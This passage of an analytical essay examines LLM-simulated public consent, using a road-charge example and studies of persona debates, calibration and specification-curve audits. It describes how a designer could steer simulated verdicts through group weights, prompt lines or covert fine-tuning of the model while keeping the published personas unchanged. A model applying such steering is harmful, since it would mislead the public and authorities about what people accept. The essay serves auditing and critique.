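The researchers could check this kind of accuracy against the raters' own answers, but they had no similar check on the moderators' reasons for choosing a jury. Thirteen of the sixteen moderators wanted diversity or equal representation, ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted, and one reduced the representation of groups that might harm minorities. Somebody who thinks every user should count equally could accept all the predictions and still reject all of these choices.

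The system can also find what Gordon and colleagues call a counterfactual jury, the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. For example, a panel of ten with three urban, five suburban and two rural seats gives the road charge its original 48.6 per cent approval. Moving one seat from suburban to urban raises approval to exactly 50 per cent, and the charge passes. A critic could use this calculation to show how easily the refusal could be reversed, but a designer could also use it to find the least noticeable way to reverse it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and want organisations to publish the composition of their juries.

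### When every group must accept

Leaving out a small group has little effect on an average. If the group has weight $w_h$ and the designer rescales the others, the total changes by

$$\frac{w_h}{1-w_h}\,(A - a_h)$$

For the rural group, this is 0.25 × 18.6, or 4.65 points. A group with a weight of 0.01 and zero approval would change the total by only about half a point.

If the rule requires every group's acceptance, the groups' weights don't matter and only the lowest approval rate counts. Leaving out the rural group raises that rate from 30 to 48 per cent. The rule protects a small minority from being outvoted only if the minority is on the list of groups, so the designer has a stronger reason to control that list.

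The designer can get the same result without excluding anybody. Urban and rural residents together have an approval rate of 49.2 per cent, so merging them into one group raises the lowest rate to 48 per cent. Unlike leaving people out, merging cannot bring every group up to 50 per cent if the overall rate is below 50. The overall rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so at least one group must be below 50 however the designer draws the boundaries.

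A designer who wants a refusal can instead split groups, which makes the proposal less likely to pass without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose that real approval is 55 per cent in every group and that the simulation adds an independent error to each, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Three groups would all reach 50 per cent about 72 per cent of the time, but ten would do so only about a third of the time.

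The bargaining formula in the resource-rational proposal is just as sensitive to a single party that gains nothing, however few people it represents. Some developers may adopt a rule for combining views without realising it. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to rely on combining people's views, often implicitly. A familiar example is a standard toxicity program built on majority labels.

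### Small minorities and future people

For a small minority, a model has less text to learn from and a researcher has fewer people to compare the model with. Gordon and colleagues' system does not fill seats from a group with too few real raters. Persona-based simulations lack this limit, because a model can generate answers for almost any group the designer names. This includes people who hardly appear in its training text, such as the 37 per cent of the world's population who, according to Wang and colleagues, have never used the internet.

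For living people, even a tiny survey can help. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models' answers with people's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions in four countries. A single respondent was closer to the human average than the synthetic data in 47.5 per cent of cases, and two respondents in 60.8 per cent. With sixteen, the human sample was significantly more reliable. A survey of sixteen rural residents could not establish whether the road charge has majority support, because the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 25 points either way. It could still show that the simulated group was badly wrong, and the residents might raise objections that no persona had mentioned.

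No such check is possible for people who don't exist yet. Suppose the authority argues that cleaner air will benefit future residents, adds them as a group with a weight of 0.10, and scales down the other weights. If the simulated future residents approve at 90 per cent, the total rises to 52.7 and the charge passes. If they approve at 20 per cent, perhaps because they inherit an expensive toll system they no longer need, the total falls to 45.7. The designer decides whether to include future residents and also writes the personas that determine their answers.

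There may still be good reasons to count future residents. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum treats some attempts to influence whose values count, how they are measured or how they are combined as good and others as bad, and argues that ethics has to tell them apart. He also points out that people could try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or, in the worst case, genocide. An authority that wants to consider future residents could publish its argument for doing so and let present residents dispute it, without inventing an approval rate for people nobody can ask.

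## Does simulated debate reduce the designer's influence?

In most of the simulations described so far, each persona answered alone. Some proposals for simulated consent, including Leike's, have the personas deliberate first, in the hope that the verdict will depend more on arguments and less on the set-up. A persona may bring up the buses if the briefing on the road charge leaves them out, and another may object if the question makes the charge sound better than it is.

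Simulated debate can only reduce the designer's influence if the personas respond to one another. Jang and colleagues surveyed 640 Korean personas on eight policy questions and also tested whether they do.

### Six personas in a room

Each debate had six personas, three from each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona read the transcript so far and spoke once. Before the debate and after each round, each persona voted privately for one of the two positions. One question, on flexible work, had too few personas on one side for a balanced debate.

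Between 35 and 50 per cent of the personas changed sides, and on six of the seven remaining questions the even split became a clear majority. The researchers also ran rooms in which all six personas agreed at the start. With GPT-6-sol, rooms ended with similar levels of support on six of the seven questions, whether they began evenly split or unanimous for either position. Sometimes a majority ended up holding a position that nobody in the room had held at first.

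On this evidence, a designer would gain little by filling a room with supporters, though that doesn't hold for every model. On climate technology, GPT-6-luna's rooms that started with six, three or no supporters of renewables ended with an average of 6.0, 4.2 and 2.3 respectively.

Two controls show how much of the movement came from the exchange of views. In the "sealed monologue", each persona spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. In the other, the personas answered the private question again without speaking. The table gives GPT-6-sol's results as the percentage choosing the position named first. All the rooms started at 50 per cent.

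| Which should come first? | After debate | After monologues | All 640 personas, surveyed alone | Model with no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, or economic growth | 95 | 95 | 90 | 100 |
| Stricter penalties, or voluntary efforts | 42 | 33 | 43 | 18 |
| Adapting to climate change, or clean energy | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 |
| Renewable technology, or recycling technology | 25 | 24 | 12 | 100 |
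| More childcare, or a better curriculum | 93 | 97 | 79 | 100 |
| Tax benefits, or cash for families | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Easier housing loans, or reserved housing | 95 | 93 | 98 | 49 |

The isolated personas ended up with nearly the same views as the debaters. In five of the six models, the 90 per cent confidence interval excluded an average difference of more than half a persona per room. Asking GPT-6-sol's personas again without having them argue changed 16 per cent of their answers but left the rooms close to an even split. Most of the change in views therefore seems to come from personas writing arguments, with or without anyone to answer them. The other personas did have some effect, mainly on penalties, the one question that had divided the 640 personas fairly evenly.

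The rooms also moved towards the position that most of the 640 personas had chosen when surveyed alone, so a designer who changes the personas would probably also change where the debates end. Jang and colleagues did not run these debates with the life stories removed, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### One line that stops the movement

In another version, the prompt for a persona's first turn included a line stating which side the persona supported. The share of personas that changed sides fell from 48 per cent to zero for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49 per cent to 1–15 per cent for the other five models.

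The line influences a persona's vote through what the persona then says. In a separate run, each persona argued its assigned side in an opening speech, and none changed sides. When the researchers hid each persona's own turns from it at the vote, 47 per cent changed sides. Hiding an ally's turns made no difference.

A designer could defend either including or omitting a line that restates a persona's position. Including it keeps the persona faithful to the person it represents, while omitting it lets the persona's position change. But on whether the environment should come before growth, support rises from 50 to 95 per cent without the line and stays at 50 with it. The designer can therefore decide whether the public appears open to persuasion, and whether to report the vote from before or after the debate. To control which way opinion moves, the designer has to change something else, such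 as the personas or the model.

A user who read a thoughtful discussion in one of Leike's simulated mini-publics would not know from the transcript whether the discussion had affected the result. Jang and colleagues had two other models grade the debates. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for rooms in which someone did. Personas in the rooms where nobody changed sides also responded to one another more often and gave reasons for both sides more often, in 86 per cent of cases compared with 61.

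### Drift towards the model's own view

The format of these debates comes from *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), in which Republican and Democratic personas discussed gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant received only the instruction "You are an American", to show the model's own leaning. All three regularly rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

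With GPT-3.5, the third participant's position hardly changed, and the partisans moved towards it. They moved most in the first round and little after the third, so the choice between no debate and one round matters more than the choice between three rounds and six. The partisans moved the same way when the researchers removed the third participant. Even two Republicans debating each other became more moderate, whereas an experiment with Labour and Conservative supporters in England found that discussion in like-minded groups increased polarisation.

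Taubenfeld and colleagues then altered the model itself. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, write 2,000 answers as a partisan and then trained it on those answers, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The debaters' descriptions stayed the same, but their views shifted towards the new leaning. After a further training step in the Republican direction, the third participant's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to 0.4. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 59 to 57 per cent. A designer could retrain a model in this way without changing any of the prompts or personas they publish.

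The models in that experiment are old, and GPT-6-sol's debates do not follow the same pattern. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose renewables every time and adaptation almost never, yet the Korean rooms ended with large majorities for the opposite positions. Perhaps newer models follow their personas more closely. But in both experiments, the debates tended to move towards a position the designer could have found beforehand with a few surveys.

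The wording of the prompt can also affect where the debate ends up. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that personas tended to converge on scientifically accurate views, but split into camps after a prompt gave them confirmation bias. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), simulated populations came to agree with the statement they were discussing, whether it said that a boat was the same boat or a different one. If personas responded the same way to statements about the road charge, the designer could get approval by having them discuss "the city should introduce the charge" and refusal by adding "not".

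### Two nuclear reactors and a real panel

The 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on the nuclear reactors Shin-Kori 5 and 6 surveyed a sample of citizens before and after they studied and discussed the issue. Jang and colleagues put their 498 personas from its first survey into 83 rooms of six. The personas read a short summary of each side's case, voted again and debated for three rounds. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

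| | First survey | After information | After debate | After debate, first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 52.8 |

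The real panel recommended resuming construction. In all six simulations, the debates ended with a majority for halting it, although every model correctly stated the panel's decision when asked directly. Sealed monologues gave results within 9 points of those from the debates.

With GPT-6-luna or Qwen, a designer could have obtained a majority for finishing the reactors by taking the vote before the debate, or for stopping them by taking it afterwards. Restating each respondent's first answer turned the majority for halting into a majority for resuming in five of the six models. These new majorities are narrow enough to be due to chance, but a report that gave only the winning side would have changed its verdict. The results with restated answers are also closer to the real panel's, mostly because the personas took the side they were told. Of the personas whose view after reading the summaries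 differed from the restated answer, 88 to 100 per cent ended on the restated side.

The panel's own figures depend on how one counts undecided members. Their share fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent during the deliberation. Support for resuming therefore rose from about 37 to 57 per cent of the whole panel, although it barely changed among those who chose a side. Under a rule requiring support from half of all participants, the plan would have failed before the deliberation and passed after it.

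The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which lasted three days and included expert presentations, questions and moderators. A more detailed simulation might do better, but its designer would have to make more choices.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the source of an argument matters by giving each persona an argument against its current position and changing only the stated source. Among GPT-6-sol's personas, 18 per cent switched sides when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34 per cent when it was attributed to an expert, 75 per cent when it had no stated source, and 93 per cent when it was attributed to the persona's own previous turn. In all six models, an argument attributed to another participant persuaded fewer personas than the same argument without a source. A designer who puts the case for the buses in the briefing without attribution may therefore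 give it about four times the effect it would have if a persona raised it in debate.

### When personas do influence each other

In other experiments, the participants influenced one another more. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave ten personas firm views for or against subsidies for electric cars and surveyed them over 20 rounds. Without discussion, every persona stayed on its side in all five models tested. With discussion, only 60 per cent of Claude Opus 5's personas stayed on their side, while GPT-4.1's remained in two separate camps.

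This result may not contradict the Korean one, because the controls differ. The personas without discussion wrote no statements, like the Korean personas who answered again without speaking, and both groups hardly changed their answers. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing others from the effect of writing arguments. It does show how much the choice of model matters to a designer who needs every group's acceptance, since personas give up their disagreements under some models but not others.

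*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of reconsidering an answer from the effect of seeing other answers. The study used multiple-choice questions, most of which have a correct answer, and examined those on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. When the copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37 per cent of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they changed 29 per cent to another copy's answer after seeing what the others had chosen.

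When simulated participants influence each other, their opinions can become less independent. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate among three copies of a model with separate reflection over the same number of rounds. Debate made unanimous wrong answers 3 to 7 percentage points more common, and over longer debates the three copies came close to providing only one independent opinion. If the same were true of rooms of six, the 498 Shin-Kori personas would provide only 83 independent opinions, and the usual margin of error would be 11 points instead of 4. A designer who reported the 4-point margin would be treating agreement produced by the debate as independent evidence.

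A further test is whether discussion brings people's choices into line with their reasons. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, used an index from research on citizens' assemblies:

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\rho(C_i,C_j)-\rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

Here $C_i$ is participant *i*'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ is their ranking of the policies, $\rho$ is the rank correlation between two participants, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs. The index is high when people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies, and people who disagree about one disagree about the other.

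Across 12 assembly topics, real deliberation raised the index by about 0.10. Simulated groups with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised it by about 0.03, and on some ethically contested topics their index fell. Their discussions scored almost as well as human ones on respect and justification, but their starting views were only about a third as far apart as those of real participants. In a small trial, Flechtner used personas based on real survey answers, which made the starting views more varied than those of real participants, but the index still did not improve.

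### Using debates to find arguments

Jang and colleagues find simulated debates more promising as a way to bring out arguments for people to consider. Their personas gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate, and about three quarters gave reasons for both sides. If a persona objects that the road charge would penalise hospital visits, the authority can judge the objection on its merits, whether or not the persona represents anybody. Jang and colleagues had no record of real people's arguments to compare with the debates, so they could not test how many important arguments the debates missed. Flechtner's transcripts give some reason for concern, since the participants rarely defended incompatible positions.

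Some scholars of deliberation also favour simulated debates as an aid to human judgement. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (2026) recommends them for training facilitators and for policy consultations that can't wait. For example, an official with three days to respond to an epidemic could show a simulated discussion to the people affected and ask them what it left out.

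In *OmouAI*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a person can dispute, revise and add to the personas' arguments. Fixed rules then evaluate the arguments against outside goals, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Somebody still has to choose the goals, and a designer who summarises a debate can leave out an awkward objection. But a resident who notices the omission can put the objection back, which isn't possible when the designer reports only an approval rate.

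## Can checking against real people limit the designer's room?

Defenders of simulated consent can reply that accuracy solves the problem. If comparisons with real people prove that the error in simulated approval never exceeds $\varepsilon$ points, the designer can change the verdict only when real approval is within $\varepsilon$ of the pass mark. Suppose 48.6 per cent of real residents would accept the road charge. With an error limit of 1 point, no configuration can report more than 49.6 per cent, so the charge fails, but with a limit of 5 points the designer could report up to 53.6 per cent.

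Such a check would also make motives irrelevant. Ana, Ben and Carla would all have to pass it, and nobody would need to know how many runs each had discarded. But it has to test whether the simulation predicts the level of approval for the proposal in question to within a few points, and the best-known successes of simulation mostly concern other things.

### Predicting the effect of a message

In a typical survey experiment, researchers show some participants a message, show others a different one or none, and compare their answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and the predictions were at least as accurate as people's forecasts.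 The correlation stayed high for experiments still unpublished at the end of GPT-4's training, so the model could not have been recalling their results. A later version of the paper, led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026.

However, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 overestimated the effects about twofold (human forecasters also tended to overestimate them) and was much less accurate on 15 further large studies.

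An effect is a difference between two averages, so any error that the averages have in common cancels:

$$(T_1 + B) - (T_0 + B) = T_1 - T_0$$

Here $T_1$ is real approval with the message, $T_0$ is real approval without it, and $B$ is the shared error. A simulation could be 20 points too favourable in both cases and still predict the effect perfectly. A correlation between predicted and real effects detects even fewer errors, because it stays the same when every predicted effect doubles. But that doubling can change the verdict. If mentioning the buses really raised approval of the road charge by 1 point, to 49.6%, the charge would fail. A simulation that started from the right level but doubled the effect would report 50.6%, and the charge would appear to pass.

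*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) also reports exaggerated effects, after repeating 156 psychology and management experiments with three models. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on another factor. It would be an interaction, for example, if the buses won over suburban residents more than rural ones.

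A model that predicts effects on real people well can even help a designer steer the consent they report. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. He warns that someone could use a model to choose the most effective harmful messages. A designer could use one to find the most persuasive true sentence for a briefing.

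### A thousand two-hour interviews

Predicting what particular people will say comes closer to simulating a vote. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey as that person. The original version of the study is often cited for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the model's accuracy divided by participants' own accuracy in reproducing their answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right.

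Park and colleagues have since rewritten the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The middle column shows the model's accuracy on 150 survey questions, and the last column shows each figure divided by the participants' own accuracy of 79.5 per cent.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers, per cent | Relative to participants' consistency, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 | 44 |
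| The most common answer for everybody | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4 | 76 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Interviews clearly help. But giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75 per cent on the relative scale, and doing so in a simulated vote would make every majority unanimous.

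For consent, the error in the average answer matters more. It was 0.31 standard deviations with demographic facts and 0.16 with interviews and survey answers. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so these errors would correspond to about 16 and 8 points. Even the smaller error is several times the 1.4 points by which the road charge fails.

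The richer personas were no better at predicting what people did with real money. In five economic games, their average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic personas and 0.28 for assuming that everyone would make the average choice. They also exaggerated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. In one of these experiments, real participants showed no significant effect, but personas with demographic facts showed a significant positive effect and personas with survey answers showed a significant negative one.

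Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", simulations of specific individuals, did not yet replicate those individuals' views in a new study.

An authority could reuse such interviews for many later proposals, and the interviews could probably be much shorter. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

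### Training on real answers

Developers can also train a model on past human answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. They report that training brought predictions 36 per cent closer to the real answers for entirely new studies, and 71 per cent closer when the training data included other conditions from the same study.

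Huang and colleagues also predicted answers more accurately when they had some real answers to the same question. When they trained three models on a small sample of those answers, the Wasserstein distance from the real distribution fell by 87 to 89 per cent. It fell by only 33 to 39 per cent when they trained the models on other questions and tested them on new questions, new populations or both. The two tests used different data, so the comparison is rough.

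Most of the larger gain came from the sample itself. The average distance was 0.81 to 0.95 for untrained models and 0.10 to 0.11 for trained ones, but it was only 0.135 for the sample's own answers, with no model involved. Training does save money, since Huang and colleagues estimate that it gives the same accuracy with 53 to 69 per cent less real data.

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, trained a model on more than 12 million published results for population groups in about 40 countries. He founded the company that sells the resulting product. On 278 questions left out of training, nearly all from familiar survey series, an average of 4.5 per cent of a group's predicted answers would have had to change to match the real ones. The figure was 5.6 per cent when every group was assumed to answer like the whole nation. But the model starts from the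 national result and predicts only how each group departs from it. For the road charge, the authority would have to supply the overall approval rate before the model could estimate the rate in the suburbs.

### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

A designer can use human answers to choose a configuration, but needs other human answers to test it. Otherwise, a configuration that fits those particular people by luck will look accurate. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins recommends splitting the human data into a calibration set and a confirmation set. The designer chooses a measure of accuracy in advance, picks the configuration that does best on the calibration set, and tests only that one on the confirmation set.

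Carla can still try 20 configurations, but she has to keep the one that best matches real people, even if it gives the charge a low approval rate. The confirmation set works only once, because if she sees a bad result, picks another configuration and tests it on the same people, she is calibrating on them too.

Cummins tried the procedure on both of his studies. In the smaller one, with 85 people, the best configuration on the calibration set gave a correlation of 0.169 between the two questionnaires. The correlation among the real participants was 0.165, so the error was 0.003 before rounding. On the confirmation set, the error was 0.381. About half of that increase came from the simulation, whose correlation fell to −0.02, and half from the real participants, whose correlation rose to 0.357. A rise of that size is unremarkable between two groups of about 42.

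In the larger study, with 500 people, the chosen configuration's agreement with the human pattern of associations was 0.877 on the calibration set and still 0.804 on the confirmation set. Cummins thinks sample size probably explains the difference between the studies. The studies also used different measures, one of error and the other of agreement, and each result comes from a single random split.

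A small calibration set can lead the designer to choose the less accurate configuration. Suppose 48 per cent of the real constituency approves of a proposal, and one configuration reports 48 per cent approval while another reports 52. The designer keeps whichever is closer to the approval rate in the calibration set. Chance would lead to the wrong choice about 40 per cent of the time with 42 people in that set, 26 per cent with 250 and 10 per cent with 1,000.

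Calibration can also show that a model does not improve accuracy. Imam used half of each survey's questions to set a rule for when to trust an earlier version of his model, then tested the rule on the other half. On a transit operator's survey, the model's adjustments would have raised the error from 5.1 to 6.2 per cent, but the rule rejected nearly all of them.

### Proposals that nobody has answered questions about

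Until residents have answered the question about the road charge, the designer can only show that the simulation is accurate on other questions and assume that it is accurate on this one too.

Checking against real people limits the designer's room to some extent. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions*, the model made its predictions before anyone had answered. But a small average error over many questions leaves a lot of uncertainty about a new question. Verasight's best simulation missed the American public's answers by an average of 6.6 points on 16 questions. If such errors follow a normal distribution around zero, their standard deviation is about 8.3 points, and about one in twenty exceeds 16 points. Even if the road charge were a typical question of this kind, simulated approval of 48.6 per cent would be compatible with real approval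 of anywhere from 32 to 65 per cent.

The designer also picks the questions for the comparison. With errors of that size on 40 questions, a designer who published only the ten best matches could truthfully report an average error of about 1.3 points. The selection can also be less blatant. Questions about fuel prices, clean air and trust in the authority are all relevant to a road charge, and a different configuration might do best on each set. Two configurations can also do equally well on average and still disagree on the question that matters, as Jang and colleagues' full and bare personas did on climate technology.

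*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) simulates how adults with different skills would evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Its review of earlier work cites the 85 per cent accuracy figure from Park and colleagues' interviews. That figure is for answers to the General Social Survey, so it doesn't show how well any persona would predict support for an AI strategy.

Often the authority wants to know what residents would accept if they understood the proposal. A poll of uninformed people can't provide that benchmark, but researchers can inform a sample first. *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to imagine living in a fictional city and vote on a street redesign based on real plans in Lausanne, with more bicycle lanes and less parking. Everyone received the same facts, some as text and pictures and others as narrated 360-degree video.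 The video group remembered more and spoke more positively about the project in later conversations with chatbots. So even an informed benchmark can depend on how the designer presents the information. The presentation may not change how people vote, however. The paper cites an earlier study of a park design in which immersive displays improved recall but did not change the outcome of a municipal ballot.

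No briefing can give people the experience of living with something that doesn't exist yet. Imam simulated how public transport users would react to a planned metro closure. A conventional formula based on travel time predicted that 9.3 per cent of the affected riders would change their behaviour. His model predicted 11.8 per cent when he gave it the formula's result as a starting point, and 45 per cent when he didn't. He has recorded the 11.8 per cent forecast in a form he can't alter, so that others can score it once the closure happens. Such a score would come too late to inform a decision about whether to go ahead with a project.

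### What a spot check could detect

A defender of simulation could answer that real people need to vote on only some of the questions. If a developer settles thousands of questions by simulation, as in Leike's plan, someone else can draw a few at random and put them to a sample of real people. The designer then can't choose the test questions.

For a single question with approval near 50 per cent, the number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap *D* between simulated and real approval is roughly

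$$n \approx \frac{1.96}{D^2}$$

with *D* as a fraction. This uses the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and assumes so many personas that chance hardly affects the simulated figure.

| Gap between simulated and real approval | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 3 points | 2,200 |
| 1.4 points | 10,000 |

A small survey can therefore expose a large error, but detecting the 1.4 points that decide the road charge would require a bigger sample than most national polls use.

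Checking several questions together can reveal a consistent lean, such as a simulated public that is always too favourable to the developer. Adding questions helps more than asking each question of more people. With honest errors as large as Verasight's, 20 questions put to 100 people each would have an 80 per cent chance of revealing an average lean of 6.1 points. The lean detectable at the same odds would fall to 5.3 points if 1,000 people answered each question, and to 2.7 points if 100 people answered each of 100 questions.

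A designer who steers only the few verdicts that matter most is harder to catch. If one verdict in every hundred has been steered, a random check of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Even then, a steered verdict that was 10 points off would hardly stand out, because nearly a quarter of the unsteered ones would be at least that far off.

Real answers can also correct a simulation. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to combine model predictions with human data in experiments, and how to divide a budget between the two. Applied to approval, the simplest version of the idea is

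$$\hat{T} = \bar{A} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - a_i)$$

where $\bar{A}$ is average approval among all the personas, $y_i$ is the real answer of resident *i*, and $a_i$ is the answer of the persona that represents that resident. If the simulation reports 56 per cent, and 49 per cent of 400 randomly chosen residents approve compared with 57 per cent of their personas, the corrected figure is 48 per cent. A designer who rewrote the personas to add 5 points everywhere would raise both simulated figures by 5, and the corrected figure would still be 48. This works only if the designer fixes the simulation before anyone draws the 400 names, since otherwise the designer could make those personas accurate and tilt the rest.

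The correction almost removes the reason to steer the simulated answers, but it makes the result depend on a real survey. If simulated and real answers had a correlation of 0.5, the best-tuned version would still need three-quarters as many people as an ordinary poll.

Neither a spot check nor a correction limits the choices that the survey copies from the simulation. The designer who mentioned the buses and left out the rural group reported 56.25 per cent approval. If real urban and suburban residents react to the buses as their personas did, a survey with the same wording and the same two groups will also find 56.25 per cent, and the simulation will look accurate. To measure the effect of those choices, the survey would have to include rural residents and omit the sentence about buses for a random half of the sample. The authority would then know by how many points the sentence changed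 approval, but it would still have to decide whether the question should include it.

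## What could an outside auditor find by rerunning the simulation?

An auditor who can't afford a survey can still rerun the simulation, given the prompts, the personas, the weights and access to the model. A rerun needs no new human answers and costs fairly little. It can show how far the reported approval depends on choices that the designer could have made differently, but not what residents think of the road charge.

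The simplest check is to rerun the simulation with nothing changed. This can expose a chance result or a misreported figure, but not a configuration chosen for its result. Most current models are consistent enough for this check. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a test in which the same 30 simulated respondents answered a questionnaire 20 times. A score of 1 would mean that every run ranked and rated the respondents identically. The models scored from 0.52 to 0.93, and 23 of 31 matched or beat the published figure of 0.78 for real people who answer twice. A model with a high score can still give different answers from those real people would give.

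To see whether other configurations would have given a different verdict, the auditor has to run them.

### The road charge in twelve versions

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed that researchers report the results of every reasonable way to analyse their data, instead of only the few they prefer. An analysis is reasonable if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. The analyst lists the decisions and the defensible options for each, runs all the combinations, and plots the results from lowest to highest. Marks below each result show which options produced it.

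Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a 2014 study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They identified five decisions behind the claim, such as which storms to exclude and how to rate a name's femininity, and 1,728 reasonable combinations of options. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates showed more deaths, but only 37 significantly supported the original finding. Critics had already published four letters, each arguing for a different analysis. The specification curve, which plots the estimates from all the combinations, lets a reader see that changing almost any arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant, without deciding which critic was right.

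Suppose the auditor finds three defensible versions of the road charge question. One gives no details, one mentions the buses, and one mentions that the charge applies to hospital visits. The hospital version lowers approval by 3 points in every group. The auditor also tries both sets of weights, by residents and by trips, and runs each combination with and without the rural group.

| Approval, per cent | Question mentions | Weights by | Rural group |
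|---|---|---|---|
| 45.6 | hospital visits | residents | included |
| 47.2 | hospital visits | trips | included |
| 48.6 | neither | residents | included |
| 50.2 | neither | trips | included |
| 50.25 | hospital visits | residents | left out |
| 50.76 | hospital visits | trips | left out |
| 51.6 | buses | residents | included |
| 53.2 | buses | trips | included |
| 53.25 | neither | residents | left out |
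| 53.76 | neither | trips | left out |
| 56.25 | buses | residents | left out |
| 56.76 | buses | trips | left out |

Nine of the twelve pass, and a designer who reported 56.25 per cent published the second-highest result available. The auditor can also see which choices raise the result most. Mentioning the buses instead of the hospital visits adds 6 points, leaving out the rural group adds between 3.6 and 4.7, and counting trips instead of residents adds at most 1.6.

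Real lists of design choices are longer. Ten choices with three options each make 59,049 configurations, but the auditor doesn't need to run them all. From a random sample of 400, the auditor could estimate the share that pass to within about 5 percentage points.

### A result near the top

Suppose the reported approval lies in the top 5 per cent of the auditor's curve. A designer like Ana, who picks one configuration without seeing any results, has a 5 per cent chance of landing there. A designer who tries 20 configurations at random and reports the highest approval has a 64 per cent chance. If one designer in ten searches this way, out of every 100 designers about six searchers and four or five honest ones will land in the top 5 per cent. The auditor has good reason to ask about unpublished runs, but would be wrong about four times in ten to treat the position on the curve as proof of searching.

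A less greedy designer is harder to catch. If Carla tries configurations at random and stops at the first that passes, her result is equally likely to be any of the passing ones. The same is true of Ana's result when it passes, so the auditor can't tell their results apart by where they lie on the curve.

The curve is more useful for judging the verdict than for judging the designer. If half of the defensible configurations fail to show consent, the authority has weak grounds for claiming it, whether it searched for a configuration that does or found one by luck.

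### Which configurations belong on the list

The auditor chooses which configurations to list, and can steer the result through that choice. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to mislead with such a list. One is to fill it with poor options. The paper cites a political science analysis with 3.6 billion combinations, which a critic, Auspurg, faulted for burying valid models among inferior ones. The other is to pad the list with near-duplicates. An auditor friendly to the authority could take the version with 51.6 per cent approval, leave out a different one of its 1,000 personas each time, and announce that the charge had passed in all 1,000 configurations.

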